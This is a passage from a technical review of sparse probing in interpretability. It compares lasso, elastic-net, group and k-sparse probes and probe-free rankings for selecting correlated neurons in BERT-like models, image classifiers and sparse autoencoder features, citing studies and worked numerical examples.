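- Replace each cluster with the average of its members and fit a lasso to the averages. In the example, the average of neurons 1 and 2 gets a weight of 0.69, which amounts to 0.35 on each. (If two members are negatively correlated, one of them needs its sign flipped first, or they will cancel.)
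- Fit a group lasso to the clusters, but penalise the length of each group's contribution to the predictions instead of the length of its weights. In the example this gives neurons 1 and 2 weights of 0.74 and −0.08.

The second result occurs because this version of the penalty does not depend on how weight is divided within a group. It therefore selects the two near-copies together without making their weights similar. The elastic net tends to produce both joint selection and similar weights, but these are different properties.

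According to Bühlmann and colleagues, clustering first helps most when clusters are tight and either only weakly related to one another or contain at most one feature each that matters. BERT's clusters at c = 0.7 are neither tight nor obviously separate, so a strict threshold is safer for this purpose.

### Pairwise elastic net

Lorbert, Eis and colleagues (2010), in *Exploiting Covariate Similarity in Sparse Regression via the Pairwise Elastic Net*, put the measured correlations into the penalty itself. Written out, one version of their cost is

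η [ Σⱼ wⱼ² + 2(1 − θ) Σ (1 − |ρᵢⱼ|) |wᵢ| |wⱼ| ]

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different neurons. Using two neurons at once costs extra if they are uncorrelated and almost nothing extra if they are near-copies. If every pair has the same correlation, the method is equivalent to an ordinary elastic net with suitably chosen strengths.

The constant θ is there because the cost isn't always convex without it. In the three-neuron example θ has to be at least 0.28, so take 0.3. The pair {1, 2} then has a factor of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 in the second sum, while each pair that includes neuron 3 has a factor of 0.7. This table compares the weights with those from the other penalties:

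| penalty | neuron 1 | neuron 2 | neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lasso, λ₁ = 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| elastic net, λ₁ = 0.2, λ₂ = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| group lasso, {1, 2} and {3}, λ = 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| group lasso, {1} and {2, 3}, λ = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| pairwise elastic net, η = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| pairwise elastic net, η = 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 |

The pairwise penalty keeps the near-copies together without requiring anyone to specify that they are a pair. But it also makes neuron 3 harder to select, even though neuron 3 is the only one that adds independent information. This happens because neuron 3 is unlike the other two, and the effect grows as their weights increase.

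Lorbert and colleagues' own tests gave mixed results. They simulated 240 features in two large clusters, with only six features that mattered. The pairwise method kept 29 features on average, the elastic net 38 and the group lasso 126. The pairwise method's weights were closer to the true ones than the elastic net's in 84% of trials, though the group lasso's were closer still. But they built the penalty from the known clusters rather than from measured correlations. When they used measured correlations, on the prostate cancer data, the pairwise method's error was 0.464, compared with 0.452 for both the lasso and the elastic net, a difference well within the noise. The case for using measured correlations is therefore mostly theoretical. The method also still outputs a list of weights, so someone has to identify the groups afterwards.

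### Group penalties on language models

Researchers don't seem to have used either penalty in a neuron probe on a language model in 2025 or 2026. The nearest case is a method for steering a model's output, from *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025). It replaces each activation z with ωz + b and learns ω and b for every neuron. An L1 penalty and a group lasso penalty push ω towards 1 and b towards 0, the values that leave a neuron unchanged. Trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences without the penalties, the method reduced the share of toxic outputs from Qwen-7B on a difficult test set from 25.2% to 15.4%. With the penalties, it worked about as well while changing only about 1% of the neurons.

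The groups in that penalty are whole layers, so the result is not evidence about correlated neurons. With strong group penalties on Gemma2-2B, the method also tended to choose the same layers for concepts as different as "elephant" and "night". The chosen layers therefore reflect where steering works best more than where the model represents a given concept.

A probe with a group penalty also needs a suitable optimiser. Rodríguez and colleagues used one with a step that sets groups with small weights to exactly zero. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) reports that plain gradient training, which lacks this step, didn't cleanly remove any attention heads from a small language model with a group penalty on the heads' weights. Plain gradient training also rarely gives exact zeros in an LCA probe.

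### Naming groups after a fit

A researcher who already has an elastic-net selection can turn it into named groups without fitting a new kind of probe. Gauraha and Parui (2016), in *Efficient Clustering of Correlated Variables and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Models*, proposed a similar sequence for the lasso: select features, add unselected ones that are strongly correlated with them, and cluster the result. For neurons, the steps could be:

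1. Fit the probe and fix the list of selected neurons.
2. On text that the probe wasn't trained on, compute the correlations between these neurons and all the others.
3. Cluster the selected neurons with distance 1 − |ρ| and a threshold such as 0.3.
4. Add each unselected neuron to the cluster with which it has the highest average |ρ|, provided that this is at least 0.7.
5. Report each group as two lists, the selected neurons and the added ones.

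In the three-neuron example with λ₂ = 0.5, the probe selects all three neurons, and the groups are {1, 2} and {3}. With λ₂ = 0.02, the probe misses neuron 2, but step 4 adds it, so the groups are the same and only the lists differ. A long list of added neurons would suggest that the penalty was too weak to keep near-copies together, or that the cut-off split them.

NeuroX includes code for the clustering, with a default threshold of 0.5. On the part-of-speech data, BERT's clusters average about four neurons at a threshold of 0.3 and 13 at the looser 0.7. If 400 selected neurons all came from different clusters of average size, the expanded list would have about 1,600 neurons at 0.3 and about 5,000, half the network, at 0.7. It would be sensible to repeat the procedure with random neurons from the same layers to see how large their groups become.

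The labels can also create correlations between neurons. Two neurons that each correlate at 0.75 with "verb", and are otherwise unrelated, correlate at 0.56 with each other, which is enough to merge them at NeuroX's default setting. Computing the correlations separately among verbs and among other words removes this effect. If the researcher then ablates a group in the running model, the ablation should include both lists.

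## Comparisons with lasso, ridge and probe-free rankings

Simpler methods may rank neurons as well as an elastic-net probe does. Two studies compared ranking methods on the hidden-state coordinates of BERT and similar models. Both found problems with the usual test of a ranking, which is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the top-ranked neurons.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

That accuracy depends both on how well the ranking orders the neurons and on how well the probe uses the neurons it gets, so a strong probe can make a poor ranking look good.

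Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the effect of the probe from that of the ranking by combining each probe with each ranking. Their 156 cases covered nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes such as gender and tense, and three layers of multilingual BERT. One probe was the elastic-net probe from LCA. The other models activations as Gaussian (bell-shaped) and ranks neurons greedily, adding at each step the neuron that most improves its predictions. They tried both probes with seven rankings: the elastic-net ranking, the Gaussian ranking, a ranking made without any probe, the reverse of each of these, and a random order.

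In almost half of the cases, all three rankings beat the random order, and the random order beat all the reversed rankings. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the linear probe with its own ranking. In other cases the Gaussian probe fitted the activations so badly that the linear probe beat it even when using neurons in random or reversed order. Someone who compared the probes only with their own rankings would have credited the winner's ranking each time.

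With the probe held fixed, the elastic-net ranking was significantly better than random. But for small sets, even the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since a greedy search gains little by adding a near-copy of a neuron it already has, while an elastic net may rank several near-copies close together. The study can't confirm this because it didn't measure correlations between neurons or include a lasso or ridge ranking.

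### Ranking neurons without a probe

The probe-free ranking uses only averages. For each label z, let qⱼ(z) be neuron j's average activation over the words with that label. The neuron's score is

rⱼ = Σ |qⱼ(z) − qⱼ(z′)|

where the sum runs over pairs of labels. If a neuron averages 0.9 on verbs and 0.2 on other words, its score for "verb" is 0.7. There is nothing to fit and there are no penalties to choose.

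For two labels and neurons rescaled to the same variance, the difference between a neuron's class averages is proportional to its correlation with the label. The probe-free ranking therefore matches that of an elastic net with a very large λ₂.

Neurons that are near-copies of each other get nearly equal scores, so they rank close together without any penalty. But the noise-cancelling neuron from the earlier example scores zero, because its average is the same for verbs and other words. The ranking also can't detect when one neuron adds nothing to another. Sajjad and colleagues point out that such methods don't model groups of neurons that work together.

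### Neurons that carry a property and neurons the model uses

Antverg and Belinkov also edited the hidden states while the model ran and recorded which words it predicted. They learned little from setting neurons to zero. They could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without causing more errors, and the choice of ranking made little difference.

Shifting the top-ranked neurons towards the average for another label worked much better:

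hⱼ → hⱼ + αⱼ (qⱼ(z′) − qⱼ(z))

The multiplier αⱼ was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and fell towards zero down the ranking. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the right word in the wrong form. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counted, but changing it to "prepared" didn't. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons of the probe-free ranking gave an error rate of 49%, and 37% of all predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. Zeroing 50 neurons from that ranking gave an error rate of 1% and never changed only the gender.

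The success rate usually kept rising until the edit covered several dozen neurons, so the effect doesn't seem to come from a single neuron. The probe-free ranking had a higher peak success rate than the elastic net in 19 of 24 cases. The elastic net was slightly ahead on English tense in all three layers, though it needed about twice as many neurons. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the probe-free ranking led in 11 cases and the elastic net in eight, with five ties. The Gaussian ranking, which had been best for probing with small sets, was generally the worst here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons that encode a property only partly overlap with those the model uses for it.

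This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is biased towards the probe-free ranking. The size of each neuron's shift depends on the difference between its class averages, and the probe-free ranking sorts neurons by that same difference. For an attribute with two labels, the top k neurons in this ranking therefore move the hidden state farther than any other k neurons would. The probe-free ranking also caused more errors of other kinds, as one would expect from a larger shift. A fairer comparison would give every edit the same overall size.

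### Measuring agreement instead of accuracy

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six rankings, including those from lasso and ridge probes. They reasoned that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be informative, so they scored each ranking by its agreement with the others.

Two scores measure how closely a method's top neurons match those of the other methods. Average overlap is the mean Jaccard overlap between the method's top neurons and those of each other method. NeuronVote also accounts for rank. Neurons receive points for appearing in the other methods' top lists, with more points for higher ranks, and those with the most points form a consensus list. NeuronVote is the Jaccard overlap between this list and the tested method's top neurons.

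The table gives results for parts of speech in BERT. The agreement scores are averages over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12. The accuracies come from a separate test, which used an unpenalised linear classifier and didn't include the elastic net.

| ranking | average overlap | NeuronVote | accuracy, 30 neurons | accuracy, 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probe-free | 0.269 | 0.532 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
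| elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 | – | – |
| lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| activation threshold | 0.156 | 0.365 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | – | – |
| random | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

(The activation-threshold method scores a neuron by the overlap between the words that activate it strongly and the words with the tag.)

Thirty random neurons gave an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and 100 random neurons did as well as the top 30 from the probe-free ranking. Accuracy therefore does little to distinguish good rankings from mediocre ones.

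Fan and colleagues also argue that evaluating rankings with a classifier favours those that come from classifiers. The accuracies are only weak evidence for this. Ridge leads, but the lasso is also a classifier, and it beats the probe-free ranking by only 0.01 with 30 neurons and not at all with 100. Antverg and Belinkov's crossed design provides better evidence that the choice of probe distorts the comparison.

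Ridge has the highest accuracy but low agreement with the other methods. Either the neurons it selects are more informative, in which case agreement is a poor guide, or accuracy is misleading here. The study does not show which explanation is correct.

### The elastic net mostly followed the lasso

In pairwise comparisons on BERT, the elastic net and lasso overlapped by up to 64%, while ridge never overlapped with any other method by more than 29%. An appendix gives further figures, since with only one voter NeuronVote is simply the Jaccard overlap with that voter:

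| | elastic net | lasso | ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| elastic net | 1 | 0.516 | 0.240 |
| lasso | 0.516 | 1 | 0.237 |
| probe-free | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.270 |

Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 0.516 share about 68% of their neurons, and two with an overlap of 0.240 share about 39%. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports an even wider gap between lasso and ridge, with only 0–25% of the L1-selected neurons among those ranked highest under L2.

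Fan and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.01 for both the lasso and the elastic net and added an L2 penalty of 0.01 for the elastic net, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. The comparison is useful because only the L2 term differs. Adding it seems to have changed about a third of the list of selected neurons. But the paper doesn't report whether the new neurons were near-copies of those the lasso had selected, as the grouping effect predicts, or how much two runs of the same probe would differ.

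### Why agreement is weak evidence

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and raise one another's scores. Their appendix suggests that this happened to some extent. They compared the elastic net with the probe-free ranking, using 15 combinations of the other four methods as voters. The elastic net won in three combinations, all of which included the lasso. The probe-free ranking won in all seven combinations without the lasso.

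Very different methods can make the same mistake because they all use the same activations and labels. If most proper nouns in the data are capitalised, every method may give a high rank to neurons that respond to capital letters. Agreement between methods makes it less likely that a neuron's rank is a quirk of one method, but it doesn't show that the neuron represents the property or that the model uses it.

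Disagreement is also hard to interpret. If the lasso selects one of two near-copies and another method selects the other, their overlap is zero, although they have found the same signal. The scores can also penalise grouping, because a method that fills five places with near-copies will overlap less with one that keeps a single copy and uses the other four places for different signals. One could compare methods fairly by first clustering correlated neurons and then counting the clusters that two lists share.

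### Correlated neurons in the last layer

If the last layer contains many correlated neurons, this is where the elastic net should have an advantage over the lasso. Fan and colleagues propose this explanation for their layer results. The table shows NeuronVote scores for parts of speech in layers 6 and 12:

| | BERT, 6 | BERT, 12 | RoBERTa, 6 | RoBERTa, 12 | XLM-R, 6 | XLM-R, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
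| probe-free | 0.550 | 0.515 | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.497 |
| elastic net | 0.544 | 0.391 | 0.495 | 0.380 | 0.531 | 0.373 |
| lasso | 0.545 | 0.395 | 0.453 | 0.350 | 0.471 | 0.267 |
| ridge | 0.405 | 0.360 | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.446 | 0.455 |

Scores for the lasso and elastic net fell sharply in the last layer of all three models, while ridge scores held up in RoBERTa and XLM-R. Fan and colleagues hypothesise that the last layers of those two models contain highly correlated neurons, which suit ridge and, to a lesser degree, the elastic net. They go further in their conclusion, saying that last-layer neurons are the hardest to interpret because they are correlated.

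However, they report no correlations between neurons, and the elastic net's lead over the lasso doesn't fit the hypothesis well. From layer 6 to layer 12, the lead grew from 0.060 to 0.106 in XLM-R but shrank from 0.042 to 0.030 in RoBERTa, and there was none in either layer of BERT. On chunking tags, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other in the last layer of every model.

Differences in scale could also explain the results. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers and recommend rescaling before any probing. Fan and colleagues don't mention rescaling. Without it, a few neurons with very large activations could rank highly under both ridge and the probe-free method, and the two would agree for that reason alone.

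### Fixing the number of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues took a different approach to selecting feed-forward units. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights, so the researcher chooses the number of neurons directly:

minimise the loss over w, with at most k of the wⱼ nonzero

Finding the best k neurons is hard because there are so many combinations. A layer of Pythia 6.9B, the largest model Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 16,384 feed-forward units, which form about 134 million pairs. Most methods therefore rank the units first, then train a new probe on the top k. They can rank units by the difference between class averages or by the weights of an L1 probe, among other options. Gurnee and colleagues also used an exact search with a one-minute time limit.

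They compared these methods on over 100 properties in seven models. The scores below are F1, which combines how many of the probe's detections are right with how many true cases it finds:

| k | random | difference of averages | L1 weights | exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.902 |

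Ranking neurons by the difference of averages did best for selecting a single neuron, but L1 did better as k, the number of neurons selected, grew. One would expect this if the top-ranked neurons included near-copies of each other, because L1 accounts for what the other neurons already contribute. The gaps are small, partly because every method started from a shortlist made with the difference of averages. That ranking took 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 7.8 seconds for L1 and 53 seconds for the exact search.

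A k-sparse probe has no term that favours correlated neurons, and selecting a near-copy uses up one of its k places. In the earlier three-neuron example, neurons 1 and 2 are near-copies and neuron 3 is independent of both. With k = 2, the best choice is neurons 1 and 3, which together explain 80% of the variance in the target, compared with 64% for neurons 1 and 2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss important but redundant neurons, and that finding them all would require repeated pruning.

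They did use an elastic net in one variant. This variant starts with many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, refits, and repeats with a smaller k. In the three-neuron example with λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5, using it to select two neurons would drop neuron 3 and keep the near-copies, which are the worse pair for prediction. Their comparison of selection methods doesn't include this variant.

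Sparse probes can still find sets of neurons that work together. In an early layer of Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested. The three neurons work together on that phrase, but they need not be strongly correlated on ordinary text, so the elastic net's grouping effect might not lead a probe to select all three. Gurnee and colleagues don't report ablating the three together.

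### No direct test of group recovery

No published experiment seems to compare the elastic net with the lasso on known groups of neurons while both select the same number of neurons. If the numbers differ, the elastic net's longer list would contain more members of any group by chance. Fan and colleagues compared lists of equal length, but they had no known groups to check them against.

In the three-neuron example, the lasso keeps neurons 1 and 3 whenever it keeps exactly two. With λ₂ = 0.5 and λ₁ = 1, the elastic net keeps 1 and 2 instead. It recovers the correlated pair but loses the independent signal, so a comparison based on accuracy would favour the lasso because the elastic net succeeded at grouping.

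Two recent studies are relevant, but neither tested whether the lasso or the elastic net recovers correlated groups. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) compared the two penalties as part of a method for improving the decisions of language-model agents. Success rates differed by less than one percentage point in all three test environments, and the elastic net kept one to five more features.

*2D Stability Selection* (2026) tested stability selection, which refits a model on many random subsamples and keeps the variables that appear often enough. The data were simulated, with an irrelevant variable correlated with the relevant ones. With at least 200 examples, the lasso version kept the irrelevant variable in 69.5% to 98.5% of training sets, while the three elastic-net versions kept it in at most 3.5%. This is encouraging, but the simulation covered only one design and did not test whether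 the elastic net keeps a whole group of correlated variables.

A direct test on neurons would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could take real activations, add several noisy copies of some informative neurons, and adjust λ₁ until both probes keep the same number of neurons. They could then measure how often each probe recovers a whole group, meaning an informative neuron and all its copies, at several levels of correlation.

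## Elastic-net classifiers on image features and sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have also fitted elastic nets to the final features of image-recognition networks and to the features of sparse autoencoders, but they did not measure whether correlated units are selected together. In the image work, they showed how to fit an elastic net to very large data sets. Sparse autoencoders raise a new problem because their features can be closely related in meaning without being correlated.

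### Replacing a network's last layer

An image classifier such as ResNet-50 turns a picture into 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of them. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, this layer has about two million weights, far too many to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the layers that compute the features and replaced the last layer with an elastic-net classifier.

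An ordinary probe can use features that the network doesn't. That can't happen at this layer, because the classifier produces the network's output, and a feature with zero weight for a class can't affect that class's score. But this is true only of the modified network, and the original may rely on other features.

### Computing the path of solutions

The penalty has the form described earlier, with an overall strength λ and a mixing weight α, where α = 1 is the lasso. When λ is large, every weight is zero. As λ falls, more features enter the model, and statisticians call the resulting series of solutions the regularisation path. Wong and colleagues computed it as follows:

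1. Standardise the features and find the smallest λ at which every weight is still zero. For squared loss this is the largest value of |(1/N) Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ| / α over all features j, where i runs over the N training images.
2. Choose 100 values of λ, from this maximum down to a thousandth of it. Each is about 7% lower than the one before.
3. Fit the model at each value in turn, starting from the previous solution. Neighbouring solutions are similar, so each fit has little left to do.

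For the fits themselves, they adapted a method called SAGA. Ordinary gradient descent on small batches is noisy, because each batch gives a slightly different slope. SAGA remembers the last slope it computed for every training example and uses these to cancel much of the noise:

w → w − γ(g − g′ + ḡ)

Here γ is the step size, g is the average slope for the current batch, g′ is the average of the stored slopes for the same examples, and ḡ is the average of all the stored slopes. As the weights settle, g and g′ become nearly equal and the noise fades.

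Storing a gradient for each of a million images would take too much memory. But in a linear model, the gradient for one image is the prediction error multiplied by the image's features, so it is enough to store the error, which is one number per class.

After each step, the solver applies the penalty to every weight v:

v → sign(v) · max(|v| − γλα, 0) / (1 + γλ(1 − α))

With γ = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and α = 0.99, a weight of 0.05 shrinks to 0.030 and a weight of 0.01 becomes exactly zero. NeuroX's training code lacks this kind of step.

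With 50,000 training images, the solver took 33 minutes on a GPU, while glmnet, the standard package for elastic nets, took nearly 13 hours on a CPU. With 1,000 images, glmnet was faster. The full ImageNet path took about six hours.

### Few features, at a small cost in accuracy

Wong and colleagues chose one solution from the path by setting aside 10% of the training data and taking the sparsest model whose accuracy on that held-out data was within 5% of the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative. On ImageNet, about 20 to 30 features per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy.

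They ran the same procedure on BERT models that classify the sentiment or toxicity of text. The table gives accuracy (%) with all the features, then only the features with the largest weights (10 for images, five for text), then only the rest.

| | original, all | original, top | original, rest | sparse, all | sparse, top | sparse, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
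| places (10 classes) | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| sentiment | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |

The top features of the sparse layer account for nearly all of its accuracy, so looking only at those gives a fair picture of how it classifies. This isn't true of the original layer, whose top five sentiment features do little better than guessing and can be removed with almost no loss of accuracy.

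The collapse of the sparse layer without its top features is less informative because, as in the masking tests of LCA, the remaining features have little or no weight. The original sentiment layer was 91.3% accurate without its own top five features, so BERT's features for this task are evidently very redundant. Wong and colleagues don't report retraining the sparse layer without its chosen features, which would have shown whether others could replace them.

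### What people could learn from the sparse layer

Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict the classifier's output. They showed online workers five of the features it used for an unnamed class, with their weights. Each feature appeared as an artificial image designed to activate it strongly. The workers then chose which of three photographs the classifier would give the highest probability of belonging to the class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the original, where guessing gives 33.3%.

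The study used an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because this training tends to make such images easier to interpret. The network's sparse layer used 39 features per class on average and was 57.7% accurate, so the result doesn't come from the 20-feature, 72%-accurate model. Five features also make up a much larger share of a decision based on 39 features than of one based on 2,048. The study therefore shows that the sparse layer's decisions are easier to predict from a few of its features, but not that each feature is easier to understand.

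The bias tests used two BERT models that flag toxic comments. The first was known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and the second had been trained to avoid this. For each feature in the sparse layers, Wong and colleagues listed the words that most affected it. In the first model, identity words made up 27% of the words for features that indicated toxicity. In the second, they no longer stood out among the words for toxicity features, but they made up 43% of the words for features that indicated a comment was not toxic.

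This suggested that the training had reversed the bias instead of removing it. To check, Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of comments that the second model had correctly flagged as toxic. The change flipped 74.4% of them to non-toxic with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the original layer, so inspecting the sparse layer had revealed a real problem in the original model. But the three examples in the paper had toxicity scores of only 0.51 or 0.52 before the change, just above the cut-off of 0.5, so the flip rate may exaggerate the size of the effect.

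In another experiment, Wong and colleagues set single features to zero. In the standard ImageNet model with a sparse layer, this was enough to correct over 30% of the mistakes. This is causal evidence about individual features, but the researchers didn't compare removing several features together with removing each one alone.

### Correlated image features went unexamined

None of the experiments measured correlations between the selected features or checked whether a refitted model would select the same ones. An appendix says that, because of the L2 penalty, highly correlated features will get nonzero coefficients at the same time along the path. The penalty doesn't guarantee this, and the claim is often false at α = 0.99, the value Wong and colleagues give for their timing tests.

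In the earlier example of two neurons with a correlation of 0.95, neuron 1 enters the model at the second of the 100 values of λ. Neuron 2 enters at the fourth with a positive weight when α = 0.5, but not until the 74th, with a negative weight, when α = 0.99. At α = 0.99, the elastic net is so close to a lasso that it can leave out one of two highly correlated neurons for most of the path.

This doesn't undermine the paper's main results, which depend on sparsity, not grouping. If anything, a list of 20 features is more useful for debugging when it doesn't contain several copies of the same one. But those 20 aren't necessarily all the features related to a class.

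### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions:

a ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

Here a is the activation vector, b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction for SAE feature j, and fⱼ is the strength of that feature on the current input. An SAE usually has many more features than the hidden state has coordinates, but only a small fraction are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, which would make it a better unit for a sparse probe than a neuron that responds to many unrelated things.

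However, the features depend on the autoencoder, much as hidden-state coordinates depend on the choice of axes. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE becomes two or more in a larger one. For example, a feature for words that start with L may split into one for uppercase "L" and one for lowercase "l". The study detects a split by adding SAE features to a sparse probe one at a time and looking for a sudden jump in the probe's score. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger SAEs contain some new features and others that mostly re-express the features of smaller SAEs.

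### Split features need not be correlated

The elastic net's grouping effect applies only to features with correlated activations. It therefore does not reunite a concept that is split into one feature for words starting with "L" and another for words starting with "l", because no word starts with both.

Suppose half of a probe's training words start with the letter, split equally between the two cases. The two SAE features then have a correlation of −0.33. If both features are either on or off, and λ₁ = 0.2 as before, the lasso gives each a weight of 0.72, and an elastic net with λ₂ = 0.5 gives each 0.41. Both methods keep both features because each feature covers words that the other misses. Selecting the two together is therefore not evidence of a grouping effect.

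Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two SAE features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. In their idealised model of splitting, the pieces share a direction but are never active together, because they divide the inputs between them.

Real SAEs contain such pairs. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined two features from an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. One is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the features activated 316 and 57 times and only seven times together. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations where neither feature was active. Both additions made the same target word more likely,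 and their effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

These two features have similar effects on the model but are almost never active at the same time. They would fail the first of the four tests of a coherent group, and an elastic net would not be particularly likely to select them together.

Zhang and Wang also explain why near-copies should be rarer among SAE features than among neurons. If two SAE features were always active together and equally strongly, the SAE could replace them with one feature whose direction is the sum of the two. The reconstruction would be the same with fewer active features, so training for sparsity favours the merger. The usual training objective doesn't penalise two features for having the same direction if they are active on different inputs. *C²R* (2026) proposes a penalty for this case that encourages the SAE to merge such features, computed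 over a whole batch of inputs instead of one input at a time.

Some related SAE features are still correlated. Zhang and Wang found that among pairs with similar directions, 21.5% were active in largely separate places, while in 15.3% one feature was active mostly where the other was. If a nested pair consists of rare, binary features and the narrower one is active in half the places where the broader one is, the two have a correlation of about 0.7. The L2 penalty could then help keep both.

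How a probe summarises a text also affects which features an elastic net groups. Many probes take each SAE feature's maximum over all the words in a text. The features for "L" and "l" are never active on the same word, but both may be active somewhere in most long texts and inactive in most short ones. They would then be positively correlated across texts, and an elastic net might group them more because of text length than because both represent the letter L.

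### Elastic-net probes on SAE features

There is very little evidence on what elastic-net probes select from SAE features. In an informal experiment in February 2026, a hobbyist trained one on SAE features from layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The data were 64 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair about AI or computers and the other about people doing similar things. The hobbyist kept the 2,000 features that individually best separated the two classes, then chose the penalties by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

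The final probe gave nonzero weights to 82 of about 16,000 SAE features. It classified every training sentence correctly and 88.5% of the validation sentences. The reported scores are consistent with three mistakes on a validation set of 26 sentences, which would be far too small for a precise estimate. There was no dense probe on the raw activations for comparison.

More importantly for grouping, cross-validation chose α = 1, so the selected "elastic net" was a lasso. The 82 features therefore provide no evidence about the effect of an L2 penalty.

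The experimenter also multiplied each selected feature's direction by its weight, added up the results, and used the sum to steer the model:

v = Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ

Pushing the activations strongly against v made the model describe itself as a woman of the sea and the moon, though it still answered yes when asked whether it was an AI. The test covered three questions and had no control, such as a random direction of the same size, so any push that strong might have produced strange answers. The test also could not show which of the 82 features mattered, or whether any of them worked as a group.

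*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) provides a better test, using SAE features from the image generator SDXL-Turbo. The comparison included the elastic-net variant from Gurnee and colleagues, which starts with up to 64 features and repeatedly refits with fewer. Baker kept α between 0.1 and 0.9 so that it couldn't become a pure lasso. For each of 20 objects, such as birds or horses, Baker tested whether the selected features could be used in the running model to remove the object from some images and add it to others.

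Suppressing the elastic net's features, with the edit strength set automatically, removed the object from 66.8% of images, and a classifier still recognised 99.2% of images of other objects. Baker's own method, which ranks features by how much more active they are on the object and uses an L2-penalised probe to decide how many to keep, scored 67.6% and 99.0%. When Baker searched over several strengths instead, the elastic net reached 69.4% and the simpler ranking 82.7%. The elastic net did better at adding objects in two of the three settings. Baker concludes that the selection methods that need little compute gave very similar results overall.

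These edits show a joint causal effect, which few of the neuron studies tested for. But Baker doesn't report how correlated the selected features were, how random sets would have performed, or what happened when only one feature of a set was removed.

### SAE features against raw activations

Most probes on SAE features use a pure L1 penalty. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of SAE probes with ordinary probes, covering 113 binary classification tasks and mainly using Gemma 2 9B. For each task, the researchers kept the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted an L1 probe to them. They compared these probes with five methods applied to the raw hidden state, including logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

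To keep the comparison fair, they tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's options would help. For each task, they picked the best method on validation data and measured its performance on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. SAE probes performed best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

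On average, SAE features didn't help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, although Kantamneni and colleagues had expected them to help most in these conditions. They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the feature wasn't active on the French phrase and the AUROC fell to 0.64.

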